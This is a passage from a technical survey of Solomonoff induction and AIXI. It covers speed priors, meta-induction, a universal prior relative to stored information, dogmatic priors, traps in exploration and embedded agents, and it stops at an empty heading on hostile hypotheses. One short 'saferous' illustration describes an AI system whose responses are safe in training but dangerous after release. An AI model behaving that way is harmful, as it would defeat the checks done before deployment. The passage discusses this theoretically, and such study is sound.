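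So a defender can appeal to convergence, which only the incomputable priors guarantee, or to approximations, for which the choice of machine may matter forever. If all acceptable approximations had to include the same programs, they would converge on data from any source in that shared pool. But they would also miss the same computable patterns, and Putnam's proof shows that there would be some. Choosing the pool would be an assumption about the world that goes beyond computability. A program that follows a fixed approximation behaves exactly as if the approximation were its prior, even if a defender regards the approximation as only a way to estimate the ideal prior's forecasts.

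### Speed priors

The main computable alternative gives up the slow programs. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "speed prior" in 2002, which penalises programs for their running time as well as their length. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study it together with a variant of their own,

$$S(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)},$$

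where t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x. Doubling the running time costs a program as much as one extra bit of length. All the strings that take more than a million steps to print have a combined probability of at most one in a million.

The penalty grows with the length of the sequence, so the regret is no longer bounded by a constant. Suppose a 1,000-bit program takes n³ steps to print n bits. The total log loss on its output is then at most 1,000 + 3 log₂ n bits, or about 1,060 bits after a million bits of output. Filan and colleagues prove that if a program can print a sequence in polynomial time (at most some fixed power of n steps), the number of wrong guesses grows no faster than the logarithm of n. For sources that involve chance, they prove that the expected number of extra errors grows no faster than √(n log n) if a program can estimate the probabilities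 in polynomial time.

Filan and colleagues could not prove the second result for Schmidhuber's original version, which in effect counts a program's length twice. A typical record of n fair coin tosses needs a program of about n bits, so its weight is about 2⁻²ⁿ, while its true probability is 2⁻ⁿ. The regret bound then grows by one bit per toss, so it gives no guarantee. They suspect that the original version does predict such sources worse.

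Both priors are computable, but computing them is very slow. The known method for the variant takes doubly exponential time. A running time of 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, for example, exceeds 10³⁰⁰ steps at n = 10. Schmidhuber's version takes exponential time in general, but only polynomial time if the data come from a polynomial-time program.

Neither speed prior can run in polynomial time on all data. The proof adds a time limit to Putnam's argument. If a program could closely approximate the variant in polynomial time, the adversary's sequence would also take only polynomial time to print. The predictor would be wrong at every step, but under the bound it can make only a logarithmic number of errors on such a sequence. Filan and colleagues observe that the speed priors and Solomonoff's prior each learn the sequences in a certain class of computations, so none of them can belong to the class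 it learns.

Speed priors therefore cannot learn some computable sequences that are slow to compute. This matters little if the world contains only patterns that are quick to compute. Filan and colleagues compare their variant with a method by Vladimir Vovk, which runs in polynomial time but requires the user to fix a time limit in advance and may fail on any source that needs longer. Their variant needs no such limit, but it takes far too long to compute.

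### Whether simplicity does the work

Solomonoff's prior gives shorter programs more weight, and a predictor that uses it learns every computable pattern. Sterkenburg argues that this guarantee comes from dominance, the inequality behind the regret bound for mixtures, although many writers infer that it comes from the extra weight on short programs. The proof needs only dominance, which holds for any mixture with positive weights, whether or not those weights depend on program length.

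Sterkenburg also proves that generating the programs with a biased coin yields exactly the same family of priors as using a fair coin, given suitable reference machines. With a biased coin, length no longer determines a program's weight. If the coin lands 1 nine times out of ten, a program of twenty 1s has probability 0.12, while a program of five 0s has probability 0.00001. Rathmanner and Hutter's derivation of Occam's razor depends on treating all strings of the same length alike, and Sterkenburg's result shows that the guarantee does not require this.

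A prior's weights affect how quickly it learns. If the patterns in the world have short programs on the chosen machine, a preference for short programs will greatly reduce the data needed. Whether they do depends on both the world and the machine, and the theorem does not establish that they do.

### The prior as a gold standard

Solomonoff said in 1997 that the prior could serve as a "gold standard" for inductive systems even though no program can compute it. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this view by comparing the prior with other ideals that people cannot reach. A program that searched every line of play to the end of the game would play perfect chess, but there are more possible games than atoms in the universe. Programs that search a small part of the tree and estimate the rest still play very well. Deep Blue, one such program, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chemists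 use approximations to quantum electrodynamics because its exact equations are too hard to solve for most molecules. A Rubik's cube can always be solved in 20 moves or fewer, and human solvers can measure themselves against that figure. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that for practical purposes it makes little difference whether an ideal is incomputable or would just take far too much computation.

They also point to working approximations. Context tree weighting is a compression method that mixes all models in which the chance of the next bit depends on at most the previous d bits. The number of these models grows doubly exponentially with d, but the method computes the mixture efficiently with a single tree. Other researchers have used ordinary compression programs to estimate how much one object helps to describe another, and used these estimates to reconstruct the evolutionary tree of 24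 mammals from their DNA. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to approximate Solomonoff's predictor. All of these methods have gaps that the ideal predictor does not. Context tree weighting covers roughly what Carnap called laws of finite span, so it cannot learn Putnam's prime-number law.

*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* questions whether the universal prior is the right ideal. It argues that any formally defined prior will sometimes contradict the idea that things with short descriptions are more probable. Given a prior P, consider the first string to which P gives a probability below some extremely small number. That definition is itself a short description of the string, so the string should have a higher probability than P gives it. A commenter objects that the definition doesn't count as a description for Solomonoff's purposes, because no program can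 use it to compute the string. The reply in the post is that nobody can be sure that physics rules out a device that could find the string.

Sterkenburg objects that the ideal gives almost no guidance. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's prior for some choice of reference machine and limits, so calling a method an approximation doesn't tell us how good it is. And no approximation that a computer can run has universal reliability, the one property that made the ideal attractive. The comparison with chess and the Rubik's cube fails here. The rules of chess determine which move is best, and someone who solves a cube in 25 moves knows that they used at least five too many. With Solomonoff's prior, the standard changes with the reference machine, and no general method can work out how far a given forecast is from it.

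Sterkenburg thinks the remaining advice is to include as many hypotheses as possible. Anyone who wants to say more has to argue for a particular machine or way of approximating, which looks just like arguing for a particular inductive bias. Sterkenburg thinks it would be more useful to ask directly which bias a learning method has and what kinds of data that bias suits.

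## A universal prior relative to the information a learner already has

Solomonoff's prior doesn't specify which reference machine to use when measuring a program's length. In September 2026, Ebtekar and colleagues proposed measuring length relative to whatever the learner can already look up. A program is then short if it needs few new instructions, even if the files it uses are long. They give up the search for an absolute kind of simplicity and defend their approach with an argument from Gerhard Schurz, who justifies induction by comparing it with the other methods people could use.

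### Schurz's meta-induction

Reichenbach tried to show that induction works if any method does, but this left open the possibility that another method might predict better. In *The Impact of Meta-Induction* (2021), Schurz gives the example of a clairvoyant who predicts every coin toss correctly, while someone projecting past frequencies is right half the time. Schurz responds by applying induction to the methods themselves. A meta-inductivist records how well each available method has predicted and uses these records to combine their forecasts. If the clairvoyant existed and announced forecasts publicly, the meta-inductivist would soon follow them.

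A method is accessible to someone who knows its past successes and its current prediction. Schurz aims only to match the best accessible method, since a method whose predictions nobody can obtain has no bearing on what to do. Putnam's proof has less force against this aim because, although some other method predicts the defeating sequence perfectly, the meta-inductivist can follow that method if it is accessible.

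Copying whichever method has the best record is not good enough. In one simulation Schurz used four "deceivers", each of which predicts wrongly exactly when someone copies it. The copier was right in the first round and wrong in every later one, while the deceivers averaged 75% correct. A weighted average of their forecasts did as well as they did on average. With suitable weights, such an average falls short of the best of m methods after n rounds by at most

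$$1.78\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}$$

per round, where the score in each round is between 0 and 1. For ten methods the shortfall is at most about 0.085 after 1,000 rounds and 0.0085 after 100,000. The bound holds for any sequence of events, provided that the learner may mix forecasts and that a mixed forecast never loses more than the average of its parts.

The justification of induction then has two steps. First, the theorem supports meta-induction without assuming anything about the world. Second, methods that project observed patterns have so far predicted better than the accessible alternatives, so following meta-induction means continuing to use them. Schurz argues that this appeal to past success is not circular, because the first step does not rely on induction.

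Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, concludes that the argument comes remarkably close to an actual justification of induction, with some qualifications. In a companion paper with the same main title, Sterkenburg objects that the argument needs a notion of optimality that still applies as the pool of methods grows. Wolpert thinks the guarantee does little to justify the induction scientists use, because they consider only a few theories at a time and don't switch between them after every observation.

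### What a learner can look up

Ebtekar and colleagues avoid the problem of a growing pool by putting every program in it from the start. They measure how accessible a program is by the length of the shortest instruction that specifies it. One way to specify *Hamlet*, for example, is to write out the whole text. A compressed file is shorter, and a one-line download command is shorter still. For a reader who has memorised the play or knows where to find a copy, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough. So accessibility depends on the information a learner already has, which they call the learner's information vantage point.

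They represent this vantage point as a reference machine plus a store of background data, q, that any program can read. For an AI that works through a computer's command line, q might hold the contents of the computer's disks and a snapshot of the web. A few lines of code can then fetch a programming language, software libraries and datasets, and assemble them into a state-of-the-art predictor. The new prior, M^q(x), is the probability that the machine prints output beginning with x when it runs a random program with access to q. If q is empty, this is the ordinary Solomonoff prior.

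A person typing at random has a reasonable chance of producing a particular program only if it is short. People also get long programs by searching for them or copying them, but then a short program can describe the search or point to the file.

A larger store of information is not always more useful. Ebtekar and colleagues mention Borges's Library of Babel, which holds every possible 410-page book. One of its books contains the answers to tomorrow's test, but the directions to that book would be about as long as the book.

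Ebtekar and colleagues also distinguish information from computing power. Anyone today can download a transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models. In 1960, before the design existed, someone with unlimited computing power might have found it by search, and they suggest that perhaps even Plato could have. But no amount of computing would have given Plato the data from modern telescopes.

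### How much a rival can win by

Let L(M^q, x) be the total log loss of the new predictor on data x. Suppose a rival predictor has code p, and let M^{p,q} be the universal predictor with both p and q in its store. The algorithmic mutual information between the rival's code and the data, relative to q, is

$$MI^q(p:x)=L(M^q,x)-L(M^{p,q},x).$$

It is the number of bits the universal predictor would save on these data if it could also read the rival's code. The main theorem of Ebtekar and colleagues is that, on any data x,

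$$L(M^q,x)-L(\text{rival},x)\;\le\;MI^q(p:x)+c,$$

where c depends only on the reference machine. An adversary may choose the data, and the rival can be any program, of any length.

The proof starts with a universal predictor that has only the rival's code p in its store. One short program makes the machine run that code, so this predictor loses at most a constant more than the rival. Adding q to the store gives M^{p,q} and raises the loss by at most another constant, because a program can ignore q. M^{p,q} therefore loses at most a constant more than the rival. By definition, M^q loses exactly MI^q(p:x) bits more than M^{p,q}, and adding the two differences gives the theorem.

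Suppose the data are 500 bits that nothing in the learner's store helps to predict. M^q loses about 500 bits on them, and a rival whose code contains all 500 bits loses none. Given that code, M^q would lose only a few bits, so the mutual information is also about 500 bits and the bound is nearly exact. If the store already held the data in a file with a 20-bit address, M^q would lose only about 20 bits plus a constant. A rival whose code contained unrelated bits instead would have almost no mutual information with the data, however long its code.

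The theorem also improves on the usual regret bound for mixtures, which depends on the length of the rival's whole description. If the rival is a randomised algorithm whose description includes a million random bits as its seed, the usual bound is about a million bits, which is useless on a shorter data set. The new bound stays small because random bits unrelated to the data don't help to predict it.

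Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a learner cannot obtain a better-informed rival by writing a program to generate one. If the generating program is r bits long and can use both the store and coin tosses, the code it produces has, on average, at most r bits plus a constant of mutual information with the data. By the same proof, the chance of exceeding this limit by 20 bits is less than one in a million. Generating a rival does not help because M^q already gives weight to the program that runs the generator and then predicts with the result.

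### Optimality without accuracy

The theorem establishes a form of universal optimality relative to all programs that contain little information about the data beyond what the learner can look up. Ebtekar and colleagues claim only that no realistic alternative would be much better than their predictor, and admit that they cannot be sure it will be accurate.

They illustrate the remaining uncertainty with a version of Goodman's "grue". Suppose some condition holds throughout an AI system's training but not after its release. Call a response "saferous" if it is safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe response in training is then also saferous, so no one can tell from the training data which of the two the system has learned.

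The predictor is still universally reliable. When a computable source generates the data, the predictor's expected regret against any rival is at most about the complexity of that source given the store. Ebtekar and colleagues put less weight on this guarantee because a learner's information limits which predictors the learner could have used instead, but not how complicated the world can be.

This is also their answer to the meta-learning result that past success cannot justify a bias to a learner that started with none. They grant that "we cannot be sure that the world adheres to any structure". They prefer accessible programs because those are the only competitors that matter, a reason that does not depend on how such programs have performed. The learner can put its past experience in the store without assuming that the future will be similar, because the extra data can raise its loss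 by at most a constant. The answer works if the aim is to do as well as one can. Someone who wants to know whether the next emerald will be green learns only that no accessible method would have done much better over a long series of predictions.

A learner's forecasts also depend on whether past data go in the store or at the start of the sequence to be predicted. If the sequence begins with a run of 0s, the probability of another 0 approaches 1 as the run grows. If the same 0s are in the store and a new sequence begins, the probability that it starts with a 1 stays above some fixed level, however many 0s there were. This is because a very short program can start a new sequence with a 1, whereas a program that switches to 1 at the end of the run has to specify the run's length. So two learners with the same information can make different forecasts, and the theorem covers both. Ebtekar and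 colleagues note that starting afresh for each problem gives a separate guarantee for each, but over 1,000 problems it multiplies the bound on total regret by 1,000.

### The limits of the theorem

M^q is incomputable, and no computable substitute has the same guarantee. Suppose a program A, whose code is in the store, approximates M^q. Putnam's adversary builds a sequence against A. A second program that runs A and confidently predicts the opposite has almost no loss on this sequence, so A's regret grows without limit. Yet the second program is only a few instructions longer than a pointer to A, so its mutual information with the sequence is close to zero. It also takes about as long to run as A.

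Some approximations compete with programs that are both short and fast. One method runs all programs in parallel and gives each a share of computing time that halves with every extra bit of length. The slowdown therefore grows exponentially with program length, from roughly a billionfold at 30 bits to 10³⁰-fold at 100 bits. Ebtekar and colleagues leave the trade-off between time and data to other work.

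Some sequences also defeat M^q itself, and a program that approximated M^q for long enough could predict them. The theorem still holds, because such a program must be given a time limit, which counts as information. To gain k bits this way, it must run for a time that grows faster than any computable function of k, which quickly becomes too long for anyone to wait. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this growth with Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers. Among those with five internal states, the longest run that ever finishes takes 47,176,870 steps. One with six states runs for so many steps before finishing that the number of atoms in the universe, multiplied by the number of femtoseconds since the Big Bang, is negligible in comparison.

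The theorem holds only for log loss. If the learner must answer 0 or 1 and is scored by the number of mistakes, an adversary can make M^q, like any deterministic learner, wrong every time by always choosing the opposite of its answer. The better of "always 0" and "always 1" makes far fewer mistakes on the resulting sequence, although neither contains any information about the data. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that this sequence is incomputable and seems unlikely to arise naturally. But many real decisions require committing to one action, and for those they only conjecture that a similar bound exists.

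The claim that no realistic method does better also needs a premise about physics. The theorem permits a rival that contains a lot of information about unseen data. To rule out designing such a rival, Ebtekar and colleagues assume a physical Church–Turing thesis, according to which every physical process is computable. An engineer's brain would then also be an algorithm and could not create information about the data. Sterkenburg considers such a thesis hard to evaluate. Even if it is true, the claim holds only if the store contains everything the rival's designer knows. For example, a trader with access to someone else's private files could beat M^q by a wide margin without violating the theorem.

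The constants depend on the reference machine. The store removes much of this dependence, because a learner that uses another programming language can look up an interpreter there and include only a pointer to it in its programs. Someone still has to choose the machine that reads the store. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest agreeing on a common machine, designed to keep the interpreters used in the proofs short.

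### How far this answers Sterkenburg

Ebtekar and colleagues note that a finite store can be built into the reference machine, which makes their predictor Solomonoff's with a particular choice of machine. It is therefore open to an objection Sterkenburg made six months earlier. He argued that the advice to approximate Solomonoff's ideal amounts to little more than including many hypotheses, because any practical method counts as an approximation for some choice of machine.

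The new proposal leaves little room to choose a machine to suit the method, because the learner's information fixes the store before anyone picks a method, and a machine tailored to one method would make the constants large. It also advises designers to give the learner all the information they have, which is more specific than advising them to include many hypotheses. Ebtekar and colleagues describe image classifiers that use water in the background to tell water birds from land birds. If M^q would make the same mistake from the same data, a better algorithm won't help much, and the designers should work out what information they have that the classifier lacks. If M^q would avoid the mistake, a better algorithm may help. Nobody can compute M^q, so designers would have to estimate what it would do.

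Sterkenburg's other complaint was that the theory does not show which approximations work better on limited data. The new theorem doesn't resolve this, because it compares rivals with M^q and not with one another. Two programs that read the same store can still have different biases, and their designers have to choose between them on other grounds.

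## AIXI: an agent that acts on a universal prior

A predictor finds out the right answer whatever it forecasts. Someone who thinks rain is unlikely still sees whether it rains. An agent also chooses actions, and it sees only the results of those it takes. If its prior leads it to expect a bridge to collapse, it will avoid the bridge and never learn whether the bridge would have held.

Regret also works less well for agents, because a rival that acted differently would have received different data. Suppose an agent's first move, left or right, determines its rewards forever. In one environment, moving left gives a reward of 1 in every round and moving right gives 0. In another, the rewards are swapped. The agent can't tell which environment it is in before it moves, so in at least one of them it has at least a 1/2 chance of earning nothing forever. A rival that makes the better first move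 there earns the maximum. So no agent can be guaranteed to do nearly as well as every computable rival in every computable environment, whereas a mixture predictor has such a guarantee against every predictor in its pool.

### How AIXI chooses its actions

Marcus Hutter defined AIXI in 2000 by combining Solomonoff's predictor with planning. In each round the agent takes an action a and then receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment ν gives the probability of each percept, given the actions and percepts so far. AIXI mixes all the environments that programs can generate, each with a positive weight, such as 2 to the power of minus its Kolmogorov complexity:

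$$\xi(e_1\ldots e_t \,\|\, a_1\ldots a_t)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e_1\ldots e_t\,\|\,a_1\ldots a_t).$$

The double bar separates the percepts, which the environment produces, from the actions, which the agent chooses. A policy π is a rule for choosing the next action based on the history. Its value in an environment is its expected total reward there, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI is the policy with the highest value in the mixture ξ. Finding its next action requires evaluating every possible future, weighting the percepts by their probability under ξ and assuming the best action at each later step.

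The same mixture provides a measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, define the universal intelligence of a policy as

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here E is the set of all computable environments, μ is one of them, K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, and V is the value of π in μ. The score Υ (upsilon) is therefore a weighted average over environments, and an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter also suggest measuring complexity relative to background knowledge such as Wikipedia, much as Ebtekar and colleagues later did for prediction. Researchers disagree about whether a high score of this kind is a sensible goal for AI.

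AIXI has the highest possible score when the measure uses the same weights as its prior, since the score is then its value in ξ. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) stresses that AIXI is therefore best on average under that prior, but not in every environment. Neither AIXI nor the measure is computable.

### A prior that makes any policy look best

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how strongly AIXI's behavior depends on the prior's weights. For any computable policy, such as "always do nothing", they construct a universal prior that makes AIXI follow it.

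The construction starts from an ordinary universal mixture ξ and adds one environment ν. As long as the agent does what π would do, ν produces percepts exactly as ξ does. After the first departure from π, it pays 0 forever. The new prior, which Leike and Hutter call dogmatic, is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where ε is a small positive number. It still gives every environment in the original pool some weight, so it is as universal as ξ. While the agent follows π, the two parts give the same probability to everything it sees, so Bayesian updating never changes their relative weights. The part that threatens permanent zero reward keeps a probability of 1/(1 + ε), and ξ keeps ε/(1 + ε). Departing from π earns nothing in the first case and at most 1 in the second, so its value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If the agent expects more than ε from following π,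 it will follow π.

Suppose an agent has two buttons. The left one gives a reward of 0.4 in every round, and the agent has never pressed the right one. It assigns probability q to the hypothesis that the right button gives a reward of 1 in every round from the first press on, and probability 1 − q to the hypothesis that the first press leads to zero reward forever, whatever the agent does next. Pressing left forever has a value of 0.4 and pressing right has a value of q, so the agent never tries the right button if q is below 0.4.

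With a dogmatic prior and ε = 0.1, q is 1/11, or about 0.09. Neither pressing the left button a million times nor watching other people press the right one would change q, because the feared environment and the ordinary ones predict the same observations as long as the agent presses only the left button. If the right button really gives a reward of 1, the agent forgoes 600,000 units of reward over those million rounds. It would try the right button only if it came to expect a reward below about 0.09 from the left one.

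The agent refuses because the feared loss is permanent. Suppose instead that a bad right button only pays 0 when pressed, and the agent can go back to the left one afterwards. Let each round's reward count 1% less than the one before. Trying the right button once then has a value of

$$\tfrac{1}{11}\cdot 1+\tfrac{10}{11}\cdot(0.99\times 0.4)\approx 0.45,$$

which beats 0.4, so the agent tries it. Only a very impatient agent, for which each round counts at least 15% less than the one before, would still refuse.

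The dogmatic prior predicts almost as well as the original prior, ξ. It gives any sequence of percepts at least 1/20 of the probability that ξ does, so its total log loss is at most about 4.3 bits higher. AIXI still learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly, but it does not learn the value of the actions it avoids.

Leike and Hutter apply the construction to simple tasks. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets every third bit right and averages 1/3, even though random guessing would average 1/2. The threat of permanent loss has no effect if the agent considers only its next reward. A different prior can make an agent with a fixed lifetime of m rounds indifferent between all actions. On the corresponding reference machine, every program begins with m random bits, which scramble the agent's m actions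 before they reach the environment.

### Intelligence scores and Pareto optimality

A dogmatic prior can also give AIXI almost the lowest possible intelligence score. For any universal prior, some computable policy scores as close to the minimum as one likes, because a program can store the worst policy's early moves in a table and do anything afterwards. Leike and Hutter build a dogmatic prior around such a policy and set ε low enough that AIXI follows that policy until later rewards count for little. If each round counts 1% less than the last, the rounds after round 459 carry less than 1% of the total weight. Measured with the original prior, this AIXI scores almost as badly as an agent that tries to minimise its reward.

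Keeping AIXI fixed and changing how the intelligence measure weights environments gives a similar result. If nearly all the weight goes to an environment that punishes AIXI's first move forever and rewards any other first move, AIXI scores close to 0 and some other policies score close to 1. Under another choice of weights, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. The claim that AIXI is maximally intelligent therefore holds only if the same reference machine defines both the agent and the test.

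Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal for every universal prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property when the class contains all computable environments, so it does not set AIXI apart, even though it resembles the head-to-head guarantees that survive the no-free-lunch theorems.

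The proof supposes that a rival policy does at least as well as π everywhere and better somewhere. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history. A program can define an environment that replays the percepts in that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The rival does worse than π there, which contradicts the assumption. The program has to contain only one finite history and one action, so it exists even if π is incomputable. The argument works for any policy π, so Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing.

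### Choosing a better machine

One reply is that the dogmatic prior comes from a contrived reference machine, and that AIXI should use a natural one. Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural, and their results do not show that any machine people would pick leads to dogmatic behaviour. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, looking for weights that would stay the same when machines repeatedly simulate other machines at random, but no such weights exist.

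Another idea is to accept only machines that can simulate some standard machine, and be simulated by it, using short interpreters. This still requires someone to choose the standard machine, and it admits some dogmatic machines. With ε = 0.001, the dogmatic machine needs an interpreter of only about 10 bits to run ordinary programs. The standard machine's interpreter for the dogmatic machine has to describe π and ε, which takes few bits if π is as simple as "do nothing".

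A predictor's designers could wait for data to correct a poor prior. An agent with a dogmatic prior sees nothing that conflicts with it, so its designers would have to find the fault by reading the prior or by forcing the agent to act against it. The fault can arise even without a hostile hypothesis that manipulates the agent.

### Exploring more, and what traps cost

The other main reply is to make the agent explore more than it would by following its prior. The usual aim is asymptotic optimality, meaning that the agent's expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position. For agents, this is the closest counterpart to universal reliability. AIXI does not achieve it in some computable environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that rules out the strong form for every deterministic policy. For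 any margin below 1/4, no such policy can guarantee that it will eventually stay within that margin of the best.

An agent using Thompson sampling draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts as if it were the true one for long enough to collect most of the reward that matters, and then draws again. In the two-button example with q = 1/11, each draw has a 1/11 chance of picking the hypothesis that the right button gives a reward of 1, so the chance that the agent has still not pressed that button after 50 draws is below 1%. If that hypothesis is true, the agent then receives 1 every round from then on.

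If the fear was correct, the agent receives 0 reward forever. A trap is a part of the environment that an agent can enter but not leave. Asymptotic optimality does not count falling into one as a failure, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its current state, and every policy is equally good once the reward is 0 whatever the agent does.

Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, has the same weakness. It predicts how much reward will follow each action, without modelling its environment. It normally takes the action with the highest prediction, but acts at random in a small fixed share of rounds. If its prior gives positive weight to the true pattern of returns, its shortfall from the best achievable reward eventually stays below a margin that its designers can make as small as they like. With two buttons and a 1% rate of random action, it presses the wrong one by accident about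 once in 200 rounds. If that button led to a trap, the agent would fall into it within 1,000 rounds with a probability above 99%.

Lattimore's BayesExp explores more deliberately and, for every universal prior, meets a weaker standard, in which the shortfall only has to vanish on average over time. But Leike and Hutter point out that it must sometimes take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. They doubt that asymptotic optimality is a good criterion and leave open what a better one would be.

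An agent doesn't need extra exploration in a world that has no traps. Leike and Hutter mention one such case, in which the agent can always get back to any situation, what happens next depends only on the current situation and action, and the agent looks further ahead as time goes on. An ordinary Bayesian agent that assumes these conditions learns to act optimally if they hold. Where traps may exist, an agent working alone has to rely on its prior, rather than trial and error, to judge which actions are safe to try.

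### Environments that contain other reasoners

The class of computable environments also excludes some situations that an intelligent agent would expect to face. No program can generate an environment that contains another AIXI, because AIXI is not computable. AIXI's prior therefore gives such an environment no weight, and the theorem that its predictions converge does not apply there.

Game theorists met this difficulty in the 1990s. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever and choose their best moves given their beliefs about each other. They showed that play approaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, if every player's prior gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use. They called this condition a grain of truth. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the best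 responses to beliefs about that same class.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example using the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Suppose every policy in the class cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Whatever weights a player puts on these policies, the best response is another policy of the same kind, so the class has a grain of truth. If the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may no longer be in the class.

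Adding the missing response to the class does not solve the problem. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that a larger class changes the other player's beliefs and therefore that player's best response, which may again be missing from the class. A solution has to be a fixed point, meaning a class that already contains the best responses to itself.

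Leike and colleagues construct such a class with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers whether a given program prints 1 with a probability above some number p, even if that program consults the same oracle. The oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. This keeps its answers consistent even for a program that works like Putnam's adversary, querying the oracle for the bit it is more likely to print and then printing the other. The oracle answers that query by tossing a fair coin, so the program prints each bit half the time. The class contains every computable policy and the best responses to a wide range of priors over the class. The oracle is not computable, but a program can produce estimates that eventually settle on its answers.

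In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues say that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's version of the problem, and they supply the missing proof. They also explain why earlier impossibility theorems do not apply. John Nachbar had shown that no class of policies can meet all four of a set of plausible conditions. One condition requires that, for every randomised policy, the class contains a deterministic policy that takes only actions the randomised policy would take with at least some minimum probability. The oracle's class breaks this condition because it contains a variant of Putnam's adversary, which in round t does the opposite of what the t-th program would do.

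In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ, as in Hibbard's game between a predictor and an evader. Wyeth and colleagues show that if both players use the oracle's class and care mostly about the next round, they end up choosing heads and tails about equally often, although neither set out to randomise. Dean Foster and Peyton Young had argued that this kind of learning must almost always fail if each payoff is changed by a tiny random amount, because a rational player randomises only when both choices are exactly equal in value. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs, and that the oracle's answers can make the two values exactly equal.

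A grain of truth in the prior does not remove the problem of traps. Leike and colleagues note that a Bayesian player who doesn't know the rules of the game may still avoid an action forever in case it causes a permanent loss. Players who use Thompson sampling do converge to a Nash equilibrium in unknown games, even if they don't know at the start that other players exist, but they also run the risks of Thompson sampling.

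### An agent that predicts its own actions

AIXI treats its own choices as coming from outside the world it models, like a person playing a video game. A simple alternative is to use Solomonoff's prior to predict actions and percepts together as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study such an agent, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. No program can generate joint AIXI's actions, so they consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions and the predictor has to learn only the percepts.

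For some sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes reliably certain that an environment is simply repeating each action back as the reward. Wyeth and Hutter show this by adapting the theorem about copied bits that also limits Solomonoff's predictor. The result changes if one rescales the forecasts at each step so that they sum to one, as Solomonoff suggested. If a program can always tell from the sequence so far whether the next bit is predictable, and if so what it will be, then the rescaled forecasts for the predictable bits converge to certainty, however an adversary fills the other positions. The rescaled predictor therefore learns any deterministic environment, whatever the agent does.

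This is universal reliability on one part of a sequence, even though the other part may follow no computable pattern. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether the result extends to environments that involve chance, but think this unlikely. The sequences on which the unscaled predictor does badly may never arise in practice, since joint AIXI might not choose the actions in them. The positive theorem covers only the percepts that follow the actions taken, so it doesn't help an agent that won't explore.

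Meulemans and colleagues combine self-prediction with a grain of truth. Their agents have a prior over "universes", which are programs that generate the agent's actions and percepts. The agents query an oracle that returns the forecasts of the mixture of all these universes, including universes whose programs query the oracle themselves. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists. Unlike a reflective oracle, it does not assign outputs to programs that fail to produce any. But all agents that use it must share one prior, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead, though that number may grow over time. A version with a reflective oracle avoids both restrictions.

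An agent of this kind treats its own choice as evidence about what others will choose. Suppose two players of the prisoner's dilemma get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. If an agent gives probability c to the other player making the same choice, it expects 3c points from cooperating and c + 5(1 − c) from defecting, so cooperating is better if c is above 5/7. For two copies of one program, c is 1 and both cooperate. Under standard game theory, both should defect because neither choice causes the other. Meulemans and colleagues favour treating one's own choice as evidence for agents that are part of the world they model. They also show that the Solomonoff prior encourages this reasoning on every reference machine, because a universe whose agents share code has a shorter description.

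Dogmatic priors can occur in this setting too. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if an agent always plans a fixed number of steps ahead, there is some reference machine and some computable environment for which it never converges on the best response to its own beliefs, even though its prior contains a grain of truth. The proof also covers Self-AIXI, an earlier design that predicts its own later actions and looks one step ahead. Its designers had conjectured that only exotic classes of hypotheses would cause such failures.

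Self-prediction may even make the problem worse. Like an ordinary agent, one that treats its actions as evidence can avoid an action because it expects bad consequences. But it can also never depart from its usual policy because it would take any departure as a sign that it lives in a universe with low rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs of this kind make that policy the agent's best response. They suggest adapting Thompson sampling to such agents, but warn that random exploration could incapacitate the agent, and they regard safe exploration as an open problem.

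## Hostile hypotheses inside the universal prior

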